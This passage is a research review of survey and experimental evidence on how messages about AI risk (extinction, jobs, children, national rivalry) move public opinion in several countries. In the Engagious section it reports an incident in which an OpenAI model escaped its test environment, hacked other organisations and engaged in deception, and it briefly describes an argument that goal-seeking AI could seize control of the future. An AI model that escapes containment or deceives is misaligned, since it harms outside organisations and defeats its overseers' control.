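### What a campaigner in China could say

The different explanations of Chinese attitudes suggest different messages:

| If attitudes come mainly from | A campaigner could say |
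|---|---|
| A tradition of technology as national development | AI can make China strong only if people keep control of it |
| Expectations of growth | One serious accident could cost the country the gains it hopes for |
| Trust in the state | The government already regulates AI and should extend its rules to the most powerful systems |
| Fear of being left behind | Nobody can afford to slow down alone, so the rules must slow everyone down |

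A campaigner who doesn't know which explanation is right could easily combine the first three messages by calling on the government to keep AI safe so that the country can benefit from it.

If people already fear becoming obsolete, a frightening message about how powerful AI will be may lead them to sign up for an AI course. A campaigner would instead have to show them that they are in a race that endangers everyone and that common rules could let them out of it.

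A campaigner in China should be careful about saying that AI has no safeguards. KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that 63% of Chinese respondents thought AI regulation was necessary and 69% thought current safeguards were sufficient, so at least 32% must have believed both. These people may agree that AI is dangerous and assume that the government is dealing with it. They would probably be more interested in a specific gap in the rules than in a general complaint.

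The policy a campaigner asks for may matter as much as how she argues for it. Corvino and Li cite a survey by the Center for Long-Term AI, a Beijing research organisation, in which 91% of Chinese respondents wanted mandatory safety and ethics rules for large models used in public-facing services. Only 27% wanted to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading American model.

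### Trust as a tradition

People who emphasize culture can reply that trust in government is part of a political tradition. In her work on biotechnology, Jasanoff described how people in each country learn which experts and institutions to believe. The fear of being left behind is partly taught as well. Chinese schools teach that the Qing dynasty missed the industrial revolution and that foreign powers humiliated China as a result, and a well-known political saying is that "those who fall behind get beaten". These lessons don't come from the labour market, though an economist may call the fear a response to it.

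Institutions and culture are connected, but trust can also disappear when an institution lets people down. Asterisk quotes a laid-off miner near Beijing who had believed in the government and the party and never imagined that his company would take advantage of him. He had grown up with the same political tradition as people who kept their jobs, but his own experience changed his mind.

Surveys that followed the same people through a political scandal or a wave of layoffs could show how much of this trust comes from tradition. If their trust in government fell and their worry about AI rose soon afterwards, campaigners would have reason to retest their messages after every such event. If people lost trust but their views on AI stayed the same, campaigners could pay less attention to the news and more to what people learned at school.

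## Experiments with warnings of human extinction

A few researchers have told people that AI could end humanity and measured how they responded, which the surveys behind the theories about culture, income and trust did not do. Most participants in these experiments were American. The warning usually makes people rate the danger somewhat higher a few minutes later, but there is almost no evidence on whether the change lasts or how people outside a few rich Western countries would respond.

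### The worry about distraction

Some critics think warnings of extinction do harm even if people believe them, because they distract from the damage AI already does, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, call this the distraction hypothesis. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that the editors of *Nature* took this view in 2023, urging people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI already poses risks. The same year, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued in *Scientific American* for focusing on real harms instead of hype about the end of humanity.

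The hypothesis could be true of individuals or of institutions. A person who reads about extinction might start to see a biased hiring program as trivial. Or people might stay worried about both, while newspapers, funders and legislators spend their limited pages, money and time on extinction.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes the argument that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, which then distract from present harms. It responds that the investment may have come from ChatGPT and then led to more talk of existential risk, and that more investment need not mean less work on present harms. Because the argument is about institutions, an experiment on individuals can't settle it, but it can test whether people who read about extinction care less about other problems.

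### Three experiments with news headlines

Hoes and Gilardi ran that test on 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The first study, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. About 86% of all participants were American. The researchers balanced the samples for gender and political ideology. They also registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to report only favorable results.

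Each study randomly assigned people to groups. One group saw five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups saw five about its immediate risks or five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

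Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed these ratings.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
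| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | under 0.01 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | under 0.01 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
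| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The adjustment accounts for the 69 hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi registered. Even if the headlines had no effect on anything, three or four of 69 tests would probably look significant at the usual 5% level.

The headlines made AI seem modestly more capable of causing a catastrophe. The rise of 0.28 on the five-point scale was 7% of the scale's range. On the ten-point scale, the rise was about 3% of the range and was not significant after the adjustment.

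Six of the seven effects on ratings of immediate risks were positive, whereas the ratings should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from them. In the first study, reading about extinction made people think AI significantly more capable of causing immediate harm, perhaps because a story about very powerful AI makes it seem more capable in general.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the second study, which just misses significance after the adjustment. That is a weaker reason to doubt the fall than it may seem, because adjusting p-values guards against reporting effects that don't exist, and so makes it easier to conclude that there was no distraction. The third study is a better reason for doubt. It was larger and found a small rise in the same rating, with a margin of error (worked out from the p-value) of about 0.3 points either way, so any real fall among its participants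 was probably no bigger than 0.2 points out of ten.

The second study was also the only one with British participants, and the article doesn't give their results separately. Chance is probably the simplest explanation for the fall, but the published figures don't rule out that the headlines distracted Britons but not Americans. They also don't show whether Britons responded to the warning as strongly as Americans did.

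Participants in the third study thought AI was less capable of causing existential risks than immediate ones, and less likely to do so, whatever they had read. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that public debate shouldn't be "either-or". The results support him for individuals, but a person can rate both dangers highly, whereas a legislator with time for one bill has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction, and concludes that the experiments don't show how warnings affect funding and regulators' attention. *Attention on existential risk from AI* looks at public attention and resources, and argues that existential risk has probably not distracted from immediate risks there either.

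### Fear, hope and support for a pause

Hoes and Gilardi asked about policies and a petition, but their article gives results only for the ratings of AI's effects. The best evidence on policy comes from an Oxford master's dissertation, which Johanna describes in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles, all of which said that future AI could cause a catastrophe if criminals misused it or people lost control of it. One article was only frightening, one emphasized promising efforts to reduce the risk, and one moved from fear to hope.

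The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Of its readers, 9% rated the existential risk from AI as "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who rated it "extremely low" was a third of the control group's. The article also had the largest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, though the differences between the three were not significant. Johanna found that these readers thought regulation more likely to work and the article more credible. If that explains the result, campaigners who want a law should spend some of their time explaining how it would help. This explanation is less certain than the articles' effect on support, because the experiment randomized which article people read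 but not how credible they found it.

Johanna warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. A commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory also pointed out that she used only one article for each tone, so something other than the tone may have caused the difference.

### News items shown to Americans and the Dutch

The Existential Risk Observatory's *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* is the only test that clearly reached beyond English-speaking countries. The Observatory is a Dutch non-profit that wants the public to know more about dangers to humanity's survival. In December 2022 it ran ten surveys with 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands, also through Prolific. Each survey used one news article or video, from outlets including CNN, the Washington Post and Salon.

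Participants first listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next century, and estimated the chance that AI would do so. Then they read or watched the item and answered again. The Observatory counted someone's awareness as raised if they added AI to their list or moved it up. On average 40% of participants did so, from 26% to 64% depending on the item. The average estimate of the chance of extinction from AI rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised the estimate by 4.8 percentage points more than articles.

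Before seeing the items, about 7% of the Americans and 11% of the Dutch named AI, according to Rethink Priorities. If half the participants lived in each country, the margin of error on that gap is about 5 points, so the gap may be due to chance. The Observatory also examined whether the items worked differently in the two countries, but its summary mentions differences only by gender, education and type of media. With 250 people in each country, a difference of less than about 9 points in the share whose awareness rose would have been hard to detect. So nothing suggests that Americans and the Dutch respond very differently, but the study doesn't show that they respond alike.

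In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans, as described in its *AI X-risk in the News*. An item from The Economist raised awareness among 52% of those who saw it. The figure was 48% for items from CNBC and CNN and for an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky in Time, and about 30% for two items from Fox News. More than 80% of participants expressed some trust in the first four outlets, compared with 55% and 62% for the Fox items. The Observatory suggests that trust explains the differences in awareness.

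That is plausible, but the items also differed in content and length. The second Time article, which the Observatory's director co-wrote, raised the average estimate of extinction by only about 4 points, while Yudkowsky's raised it by 11. With 50 people per item, the margin of error on the gap between The Economist and Fox News is about 19 points, almost as large as the gap itself. Showing people the same article under two different logos would be a better test of trust.

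### Why asking twice exaggerates the effect

The Observatory's results look much stronger than those of Hoes and Gilardi, but much of the difference probably comes from the method. As at the Harvard event, people may have given the answer they thought was expected, or named AI because it was fresh in their minds. A comparison group that watched something else about AI would at least have shown how many people change their answers anyway.

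Counting only the people who raised their estimates makes the problem worse. Some people will give a higher answer the second time for no particular reason, and they should be weighed against those who give a lower one. The average estimate avoids this fault because decreases offset increases, but it can still go up because people want to please.

Prolific's users also agree to read or watch whatever the researchers give them, whereas most people would scroll past the same item. One commenter on the study noted that Prolific's users tend to be liberal and educated, and that 74% had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. The average effect may therefore not apply to the American public, which could respond less strongly or more strongly.

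The Observatory also did not follow up with participants. It cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. If half persisted here, the rise of 6.8 points would shrink to about 3.4. But Battiston and colleagues tested a message about jobs, which may be a better guide than a general rule, and found no remaining effect on policy views after two months.

A pilot study by Wilson used a still weaker design, which relied on people's own judgment of how much their concern had changed. After reading a three-minute article on superintelligence, 52% said it had made them moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks. Some may have overstated the change out of politeness.

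### Written arguments and their counterarguments

A survey by AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, shows that such answers can be unsteady. The survey's report, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, covers four polls of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main poll. People estimated the chance that very advanced AI would make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated it again.

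AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes the argument that people will build AI systems that pursue goals by themselves, but won't work out how to make those goals compatible with human welfare. In this argument, the systems will be competent enough to gain the power to achieve their goals, and will therefore control the future.

In the main poll, 20% of participants raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% gave the same answer. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. The Observatory's method would count the arguments as having worked on 20% of people, although nearly as many lowered their estimates. If people were equally likely to raise or lower their estimates, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 6% of the time.

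The first poll was much smaller and listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. When the researchers removed the counterarguments in later polls, estimates rose overall. This is the only one of these tests that compares warnings with and without counterarguments, and it suggests that counterarguments can more than offset a warning. But the evidence is weak, because the researchers ran the polls one after another and did not randomly assign participants to see the counterarguments.

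In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 23.4% of the Americans who explained why they disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and 8.8% said people would keep AI under control. Many thought other threats were more urgent.

One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. The researchers introduced it as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but it said only that AI might contribute substantially to music. People rated it the third most compelling, though it was the third worst at raising their estimates of the risk. This mismatch is another reason to be cautious about the ranking in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, where Americans put extinction messages last.

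The argument from expert opinion was the worst at raising estimates. It mentioned experts who put the chance of extinction at, for example, 5%, while the participants had started with an average of 24% and a median of 11%. A commenter suggested that the experts' figure lowered some participants' estimates. A reader who had guessed 20% could reasonably find 5% reassuring, even though campaigners often quote such figures to show that the danger is serious. Only about 45 people read each argument, so even this result could easily be a fluke.

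### An audience that had chosen to come

People at the Harvard event that Kestin and Soares studied also heard counterarguments, and many of them still raised their estimates. The results may differ because Soares was there to answer, while the people who read AI Impacts' counterarguments saw no reply. If so, a campaigner should expect to do better in a debate than with a leaflet that her opponents can criticise without a reply. But the audiences were so different that there are many other possible explanations.

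At Harvard, changes in people's estimates varied with how much they already knew. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal about the subject, 22% raised their estimates and 3% lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. People who knew little and people who knew a lot had given similar estimates before the event, but afterwards those who had known less tended to give higher ones. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers. They may have learned something the others already knew, or they may be easier to persuade in either direction.

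These results are hard to apply to people who would not attend such a talk. Almost half of the 89 people in the analysis had heard a great deal about the subject or considered themselves experts. Before Soares spoke, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which left little room for an increase. Afterwards, 96% agreed, and the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%.

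Of the 129 people who answered the first survey, 40 could not be matched to an answer in the second. If people who found the talk unconvincing were more likely to leave early or skip the second survey, the figures exaggerate the talk's effect on the whole audience.

### How many people think of AI without prompting

The Existential Risk Observatory has repeated its question about the three most likely causes of extinction several times in the United States, without showing people a message first. *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share who named AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. Answers such as "robots" and "computers" counted as AI, but "technology" did not.

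The Observatory calls this a rough measure. Some participants don't take the questions seriously or contradict themselves, and the Observatory doesn't consider the 34% very meaningful by itself. It is more confident that awareness rose during 2026, which it attributes to faster progress in AI and a summer of news about rogue AI. With 300 participants, the margin of error on a rise from 24% to 34% is about 7 points, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But the participants again came from Prolific, and people who use such a website may come across AI more often than others do.

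"Aware" is also slightly misleading, because someone who worries about AI but thinks nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic are more likely to cause extinction would count as unaware. When YouGov asked Americans directly in 2023 whether they were concerned that AI would end the human race, 46% said they were very or somewhat concerned.

In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults nearly the same open question and weighted the answers to represent the population. It estimated that 9% would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction. The American figure that spring was 15%, but it was not weighted, so the real difference between the two countries may have been smaller.

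Even people who expect extinction may not treat it as a political issue. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, which implies that about 7% of those who expected extinction named it, compared with about 5% of other voters. A campaigner could therefore convince many people that AI may kill them without changing which issues they vote on.

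### Countries where nobody has run the test

No published randomized experiment appears to have tested a warning of extinction from AI outside the United States and Britain, or in a language other than English. Some studies come close. *Medien zwischen Angstmachern und Hoffnungsstiftern* describes a randomized experiment in German on media coverage of AI's opportunities and risks, and the Germans and Italians in Battiston and colleagues' experiment read about jobs. An experiment in China examined who should deliver a message about AI. Corvino and Li surveyed Chinese students about extinction but did not show them a warning.

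A campaigner in Seoul or Delhi who warns of extinction is therefore relying on evidence from Americans, some Britons and a few hundred Dutch people at most. Researchers could start testing these warnings elsewhere quite cheaply, because Hoes and Gilardi have published their headlines and data. A team in South Korea, for example, could translate the headlines about existential risk and show them to one random group but not another. If answers on the five-point scale typically vary by about 1.2 points, about 300 people in each group would give the team an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the 0.28 points in the first American study.

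If Koreans responded half as strongly as Americans, the researchers would need about 2,300 people in each of four groups, two in each country, to have the same chance of detecting the difference.

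## Experiments with nearer harms such as job loss and danger to children

Warnings of extinction make Americans rate the danger from AI somewhat higher, but few of them treat it as a political issue. Some campaigners have concluded that they should talk about nearer harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, published in November 2025, Philip Trippenbach and three colleagues advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead of extinction.

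Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, one for the Centre for Future Generations and one for Blue State, a campaign agency. These organisations campaign on AI or help others to do so, so they have an interest in finding a message that works. They accept that AI could cause extinction, and hope that public pressure over nearer harms will lead to rules that also prevent it.

### Why extinction might be a poor subject

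Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons. People defend themselves against reminders of their own death, often by dismissing them. They underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of AI rapidly improving itself seems unrealistic. They remember information better when they can relate it to their own lives, which is easier with a lost job than with a machine takeover that has never happened.

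The researchers acknowledge they have no direct experimental evidence that any of this applies to AI. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about extinction made Americans think AI more capable of causing it, which suggests that people don't simply dismiss reminders of death. But people may believe a warning and still avoid thinking about it, which would help explain why so few voters who expect extinction name AI as a top issue.

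The film *The Day After* (1983) seems to contradict this theory, because it was about nuclear war and still affected public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that nuclear war was not abstract in 1983, since everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many people remembered bombed cities. If they are right, warnings about AI could become more effective once AI has done something frightening.

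### The survey in five countries

The paper uses a June 2025 opinion survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. It also uses a separate test of messages, which took place only in the United States.

In the survey, 57% of people were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Among parents, 52% worried that their child would become friends with an AI, and 69% that their child would start a romantic relationship with one. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite the survey as one of several polls in which around 60% were concerned about losing control of AI, so it gives little reason to think that nearer harms worry more people than loss of control does.

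A better reason for connecting AI with other issues is that AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment when people named important problems without prompting. A campaigner who talks about AI as a cause of unemployment can appeal to a concern people already have, although she then has to persuade them that AI matters more than the other causes.

These figures combine all five countries, so they don't show whether the French worry about the same things as Americans. There is some reason to expect differences. The paper cites a European survey in which over 60% of respondents viewed robots and AI at work positively, and notes that European workers generally have stronger legal protection than American workers.

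### How the American test ranked the messages

For the message test, Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. The test used MaxDiff, the ranking method described earlier, and 1,063 people answered it online on 20 and 21 October 2025.

Each person answered 15 questions, and each question showed four of the messages, chosen at random. A respondent therefore saw each message three or four times on average, alongside different alternatives. The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. They weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

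A simple way to score such a test is to take the number of times people picked a message as most compelling, subtract the number of times they picked it as least compelling, and divide by the number of times it appeared. A message that appeared 3,500 times and was picked as most compelling 1,200 times and least compelling 850 times would score 0.1. A score of zero means that people picked the message as most compelling and least compelling equally often.

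Messages about jobs had the highest average, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while inequality, mental health and existential risk did worse. In the detailed results, existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's summary says it came last in every group.

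When each theme has only three messages, a single message can change a theme's rank. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, did so badly that it brought the theme's average down from zero to a negative number. Better-written messages might similarly have raised the average for existential risk. The result for weapons of mass destruction, which could kill enormous numbers of people, also suggests that Americans don't reject every message about catastrophe.

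The ranking also can't show whether any message is better than saying nothing. Suppose 50% of people support a law without seeing any message. The table shows two invented cases.

| Message | Support if every message helps | Support if every message backfires |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Jobs | 60% | 49% |
| Children | 59% | 48% |
| Weapons | 57% | 46% |
| Extinction | 56% | 44% |

If people pick the message that persuades them most, both cases produce the same ranking, with jobs first and extinction last. But in the first case even the extinction message gains 6 points, while in the second even the jobs message loses 1 point. MaxDiff can't distinguish between the two cases because it has no control group that sees no message.

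The message that ranks lowest on average can still strongly move a small group of people. Such a group matters more to a campaigner who needs a few thousand volunteers than to one who needs a majority. Trippenbach and colleagues say that early warnings of mortal danger moved people in the AI safety community to act, though they consider such people unusual.

Their focus groups also raise a doubt about the winning theme. People cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. Concern for children may be easier to turn into a political demand, because parents can't protect their children from a product by learning new skills. But the evidence for the children's theme is a ranking and some polls, which don't measure how much a message about children would change people's views.

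### What a warning about jobs changed in three countries

Battiston and colleagues ran an experiment in the United States, Germany and Italy that had a comparison group and was registered in advance. They tested three statements by an invented politician. The pessimistic one about AI and jobs raised demand for political intervention, but the researchers could no longer detect the effect two months later.

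Most people already believed the warning. Before reading it, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 24% expected an increase. Few knew much about the technology. Only about a quarter correctly answered that systems such as ChatGPT work by prediction, rather than by following fixed rules or replicating the human brain.

The statements also didn't significantly change people's estimates of the chance that they would lose their own job to automation or AI. If anything, readers became slightly more optimistic. They seem to have responded out of concern for society as a whole, which doesn't fit the theory that messages about jobs work because people apply them to themselves. But the statement was about the economy in general, and a message about a person's own work may have a different effect. Battiston and colleagues cite an unpublished experiment by Anelli and others in which workers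 watched videos of AI performing the main task of their occupation. The videos affected support for restrictive policies such as AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for conventional redistribution.

Battiston and colleagues report no significant differences by country, but the separate results for each country in their appendix make that hard to accept. The table shows the effects of the pessimistic statement in percentage points, with an asterisk where an effect is not significant at the 5% level.

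| Outcome | United States | Germany | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | +6.3 | +2.7* | +10.8 |
| Gives job losses as a reason | +11.5 | +7.0 | +17.3 |
| Supports redistribution | +3.6 | +0.1* | +2.7* |
| Supports constraints on big technology companies | +3.0* | +1.0* | +2.2* |
| Willing to sign a petition | +2.4* | +1.2* | −0.7* |

The effect on the demand for intervention was 8.1 points larger in Italy than in Germany, with a margin of error of about 6 points (calculated from the published standard errors). The researchers examined nine outcomes for each of three statements, so chance could produce a gap or two like this. But the gap on job losses was 10.3 points with a similar margin, which is much harder to attribute to chance. Italians probably responded more strongly than Germans.

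The German result should worry campaigners most, because the warning made Germans more likely to mention job losses but did not significantly raise their support for intervention or for any of the policies in the experiment. Strong protection for workers doesn't easily explain this, since Italian employees have considerable protection too.

The balanced statement softened its warning by mentioning AI's benefits, and promised both to promote AI and to protect workers. Across the three countries, it reduced people's willingness to sign a petition by 3.5 points. The optimistic statement reduced it by 3 points, and the pessimistic statement had no significant effect.

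Among people over 65, however, the pessimistic statement raised willingness to sign the matching petition by 7.7 points. This age group was also the most receptive to messages about jobs and children in the American MaxDiff. Retired people have less reason to fear for their own jobs, so they may be thinking of their children and grandchildren. But the researchers examined many groups, and at least one was likely to stand out by chance.

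### Two commercial tests in Britain

British researchers have tested messages in favour of AI and warnings about it. Teneo, a consultancy that advises companies on communication, wrote *Persuasion with Precision* (2026) to show them how to win the argument. In the first quarter of 2026, it randomly assigned 2,004 British adults to read one of five messages in favour of AI, each about 150 words long, or no message.

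Support for increasing the use of AI was 45% in the comparison group and 56% among people who read that AI would improve public services. With about 330 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference is roughly 8 points, so this 11-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. None of the other four messages made a significant difference. When people explained what they liked about the public services message, they mostly mentioned practical improvements in the National Health Service, such as shorter waiting times.

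Another message said that rules and safeguards could make AI safe. Readers rated it highly for credibility and relevance, but their support for AI was 45%, the same as in the comparison group. A message can therefore appeal to people without changing their minds, which is the main reason to be careful with the American MaxDiff. The test also shows that warnings about AI have to compete with opponents' promises, such as shorter hospital waiting times, which affect people's lives at least as directly as jobs do.

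Teneo also asked people to choose AI's most important drawback from a list. The most common choice, at 24%, was that AI is developing faster than the rules for it and may cause large-scale or irreversible harm in unpredictable ways. Fraud and abuse came second at 22%, and the loss of middle-income jobs third at 15%. This is nearly the reverse of the American ranking, in which jobs came first and existential risk last.

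The two results don't prove that Britons and Americans differ. Teneo asked which drawback was most important, not which message would make people act, and "large-scale harm" is vaguer and less alarming than extinction. Britons also worry a lot about work. In a 2026 survey by King's College London, six in ten expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates. Still, Teneo's result is a reason not to assume that jobs will be the strongest theme in Britain.

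The other British test did include warnings. *What the UK public thinks about AI*, by the consultancy Diffusion, reports on the survey of 2,774 adults mentioned earlier. Diffusion used a dial test, in which people listen and move a slider, starting at 50, between 0 and 100 to show how persuasive they find each moment. Everyone heard all five messages in random order and rated each again afterwards.

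The warning about long-term risks, which called for keeping AI under human control, finished lowest on the slider, at 66. A message about protecting workers finished at 69, and one calling for an independent regulator at 72. In the ratings afterwards, the warning was rated higher than a message about innovation and growth, which came last at 67. A message about making AI companies pay for creative work was rated highest, at 75.

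On the slider, the long-term warning therefore scored less than three points below the message about workers, and well above the midpoint. It may have scored lower for reasons other than its subject. Diffusion concludes that the best messages named who was responsible, what harm they were doing and what should be done about it. The long-term warning was more abstract, so a version that named particular companies and a particular law might have done better.

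The regulator message is useful to people worried about catastrophe, even though it was about keeping Britain's digital infrastructure safe. It proposed an independent body with legal powers to test, audit and switch off unsafe AI systems. When the recording reached that proposal, ratings rose by 11 to 18 points in each of the six groups into which Diffusion divided the public. Campaigners in Britain could therefore ask for a power to switch off unsafe AI without first convincing people that AI may kill them.

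Diffusion's five focus groups, held in April 2026, were less receptive to the idea of losing control of AI. One woman called it "scaremongering" and compared it with the fears about computers failing in the year 2000. Another said that people could simply pull out the plug. The survey didn't randomly assign anyone to hear no message, so the ratings don't show whether any of the five messages changed people's views.

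### Moving from present harms to future ones

Campaigners can cover both near and distant harms by starting with one and moving on to the other. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, describes an American test of this approach. The firm played scripts to focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in late July and again in August 2026.

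The script that worked best with all four groups had four parts:

1. Current problems, such as lost jobs, harm to children, data centres and loss of privacy.
2. The Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its isolated test environment, hacked other organisations and engaged in deception.
3. Future dangers, including people using AI to cause a catastrophe and AI itself threatening humanity.
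4. Six specific measures, including government testing, compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch" for emergencies.

Engagious had expected that people who heard about familiar problems first would find the later warning more credible. In July, hearing about those problems first was not enough. The July script supported the warning with statements by the heads of AI companies, which convinced the liberals fairly well but not the conservatives. In August, Engagious replaced those statements with the story of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. They no longer thought the future dangers were implausible.

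The evidence for the sequence is weaker than the success of the final script suggests, because Engagious changed the evidence for the warning between the two rounds but not the order of its parts. A script that opened with the incident and never mentioned jobs might have done as well. Engagious also made other changes, such as admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction. The report doesn't give the size of the groups or mention a comparison group, so the results can suggest a message to test but can't show how much it would persuade the public.

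The reaction to the incident fits the explanation Trippenbach and colleagues gave for *The Day After*. Their ranking may also be out of date, because the Americans who put existential risk last in October 2025 had no comparable event to think of. If campaigners repeated the MaxDiff now with a message about the incident, the result could be quite different.

The conservatives accepted government regulation grudgingly, and were more open to specific measures than to "more regulation" in general. Some liberals worried that companies would flout the rules or that government would enforce them badly. Both groups cared about AI's effects on children's education and development. The claim that AI makes adults dumber did not work well, and people who used AI didn't think it was doing this to them.

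### Whether worry about near harms leads to rules against catastrophe

Trippenbach and colleagues think a campaign about jobs or children can also help address catastrophic risk, although it could succeed without doing so. They argue that people worried about different harms put pressure on politicians, who respond with general rules for AI. For example, chatbots may have contributed to teenagers' suicides, and anger about these deaths could lead to compulsory testing, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Governments could later use the same rules and institutions against larger dangers.

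They compare this with environmental policy, where separate concerns about air quality, wildlife and energy became a common cause. The United States passed the Clean Air Act of 1970 mainly to deal with pollution that was already harming people, and in 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that it also covered greenhouse gases. A law against a near harm could then be used against a more distant one, but this took 37 years, which may be far too slow for AI.

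Much depends on which rules the campaign wins.

| Rule | Likely effect on the risk of losing control of AI |
|---|---|
| Age limits and parental controls for chatbots | Almost none |
| Retraining for workers | Almost none |
| Compulsory testing before release | Useful if the tests cover dangerous abilities, but too late if the harm happens during development |
| Audits and protection for whistleblowers | Could reveal dangerous practices inside companies |
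| Legal liability | Gives companies a reason to be careful, though none could pay for a catastrophe |

Trippenbach and colleagues recognise that a campaign could stall after winning only measures like age limits. Politicians might find it easier to refuse stronger rules once they had done something for children. Campaigners would therefore need to ask for testing and audits from the beginning.

The claim also depends on whether people who worry about near harms support the broader rules. The experiments on jobs provide only modest evidence that they do. Menon and Zhang's warnings did not raise support for limits on automation. In the three-country experiment, the optimistic statement increased support for constraints on technology companies about as much as the pessimistic one did. Neither experiment measured support for rules designed to prevent a catastrophe.

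Trippenbach and colleagues also found in Google search data that worldwide searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, then rose along with searches for "AI suicide" and "AI extinction" after news about the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California. News about a near harm may have made some people curious about regulation and even about extinction. But searches don't show what people think about either topic, and the researchers warn that search data are volatile and don't necessarily predict lasting mobilisation.

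Engagious' first round of focus groups was more promising. Participants supported all six measures whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. If this is also true of the American public, campaigners can win support for a kill switch or government testing from people who don't share their main concern. The focus groups can't show that hearing about jobs and children created this support, since participants might have favoured the measures anyway.

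Such support may be easy to lose. Someone who wants a kill switch because chatbots harm children has little reason to defend it if a company promises safer chatbots in return for removing it. To test this, researchers could randomly assign people to hear about near harms, catastrophe, both or neither, and ask whether they support a kill switch. They could then ask everyone whether they would give up the kill switch in return for a promise of safer chatbots.

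## Arguments from national rivalry, and the choice of speaker

An American campaigner who asks for compulsory testing or a kill switch will eventually hear that China will win if the United States slows down. She can't use the same answer in every country, because people elsewhere may have a different rival or none at all. A scientist or official whom one public trusts may also be unknown or disliked in another country. Researchers have tested rivalry arguments and the choice of speaker much less than the subject of the message.

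### An experiment on the arms race

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe's 2019 report, which compared how Americans respond to "AI" and "robots", also contains an experiment on rivalry with China. According to GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, all the American participants first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, and that the United States and China were investing billions of dollars in systems for purposes such as surveillance, propaganda and autonomous weapons. A control group read nothing else, and everyone else read one of three short news articles.

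| Article | Argument | Person quoted |
|---|---|---|
| Nationalist | The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China | A senior National Security Council official |
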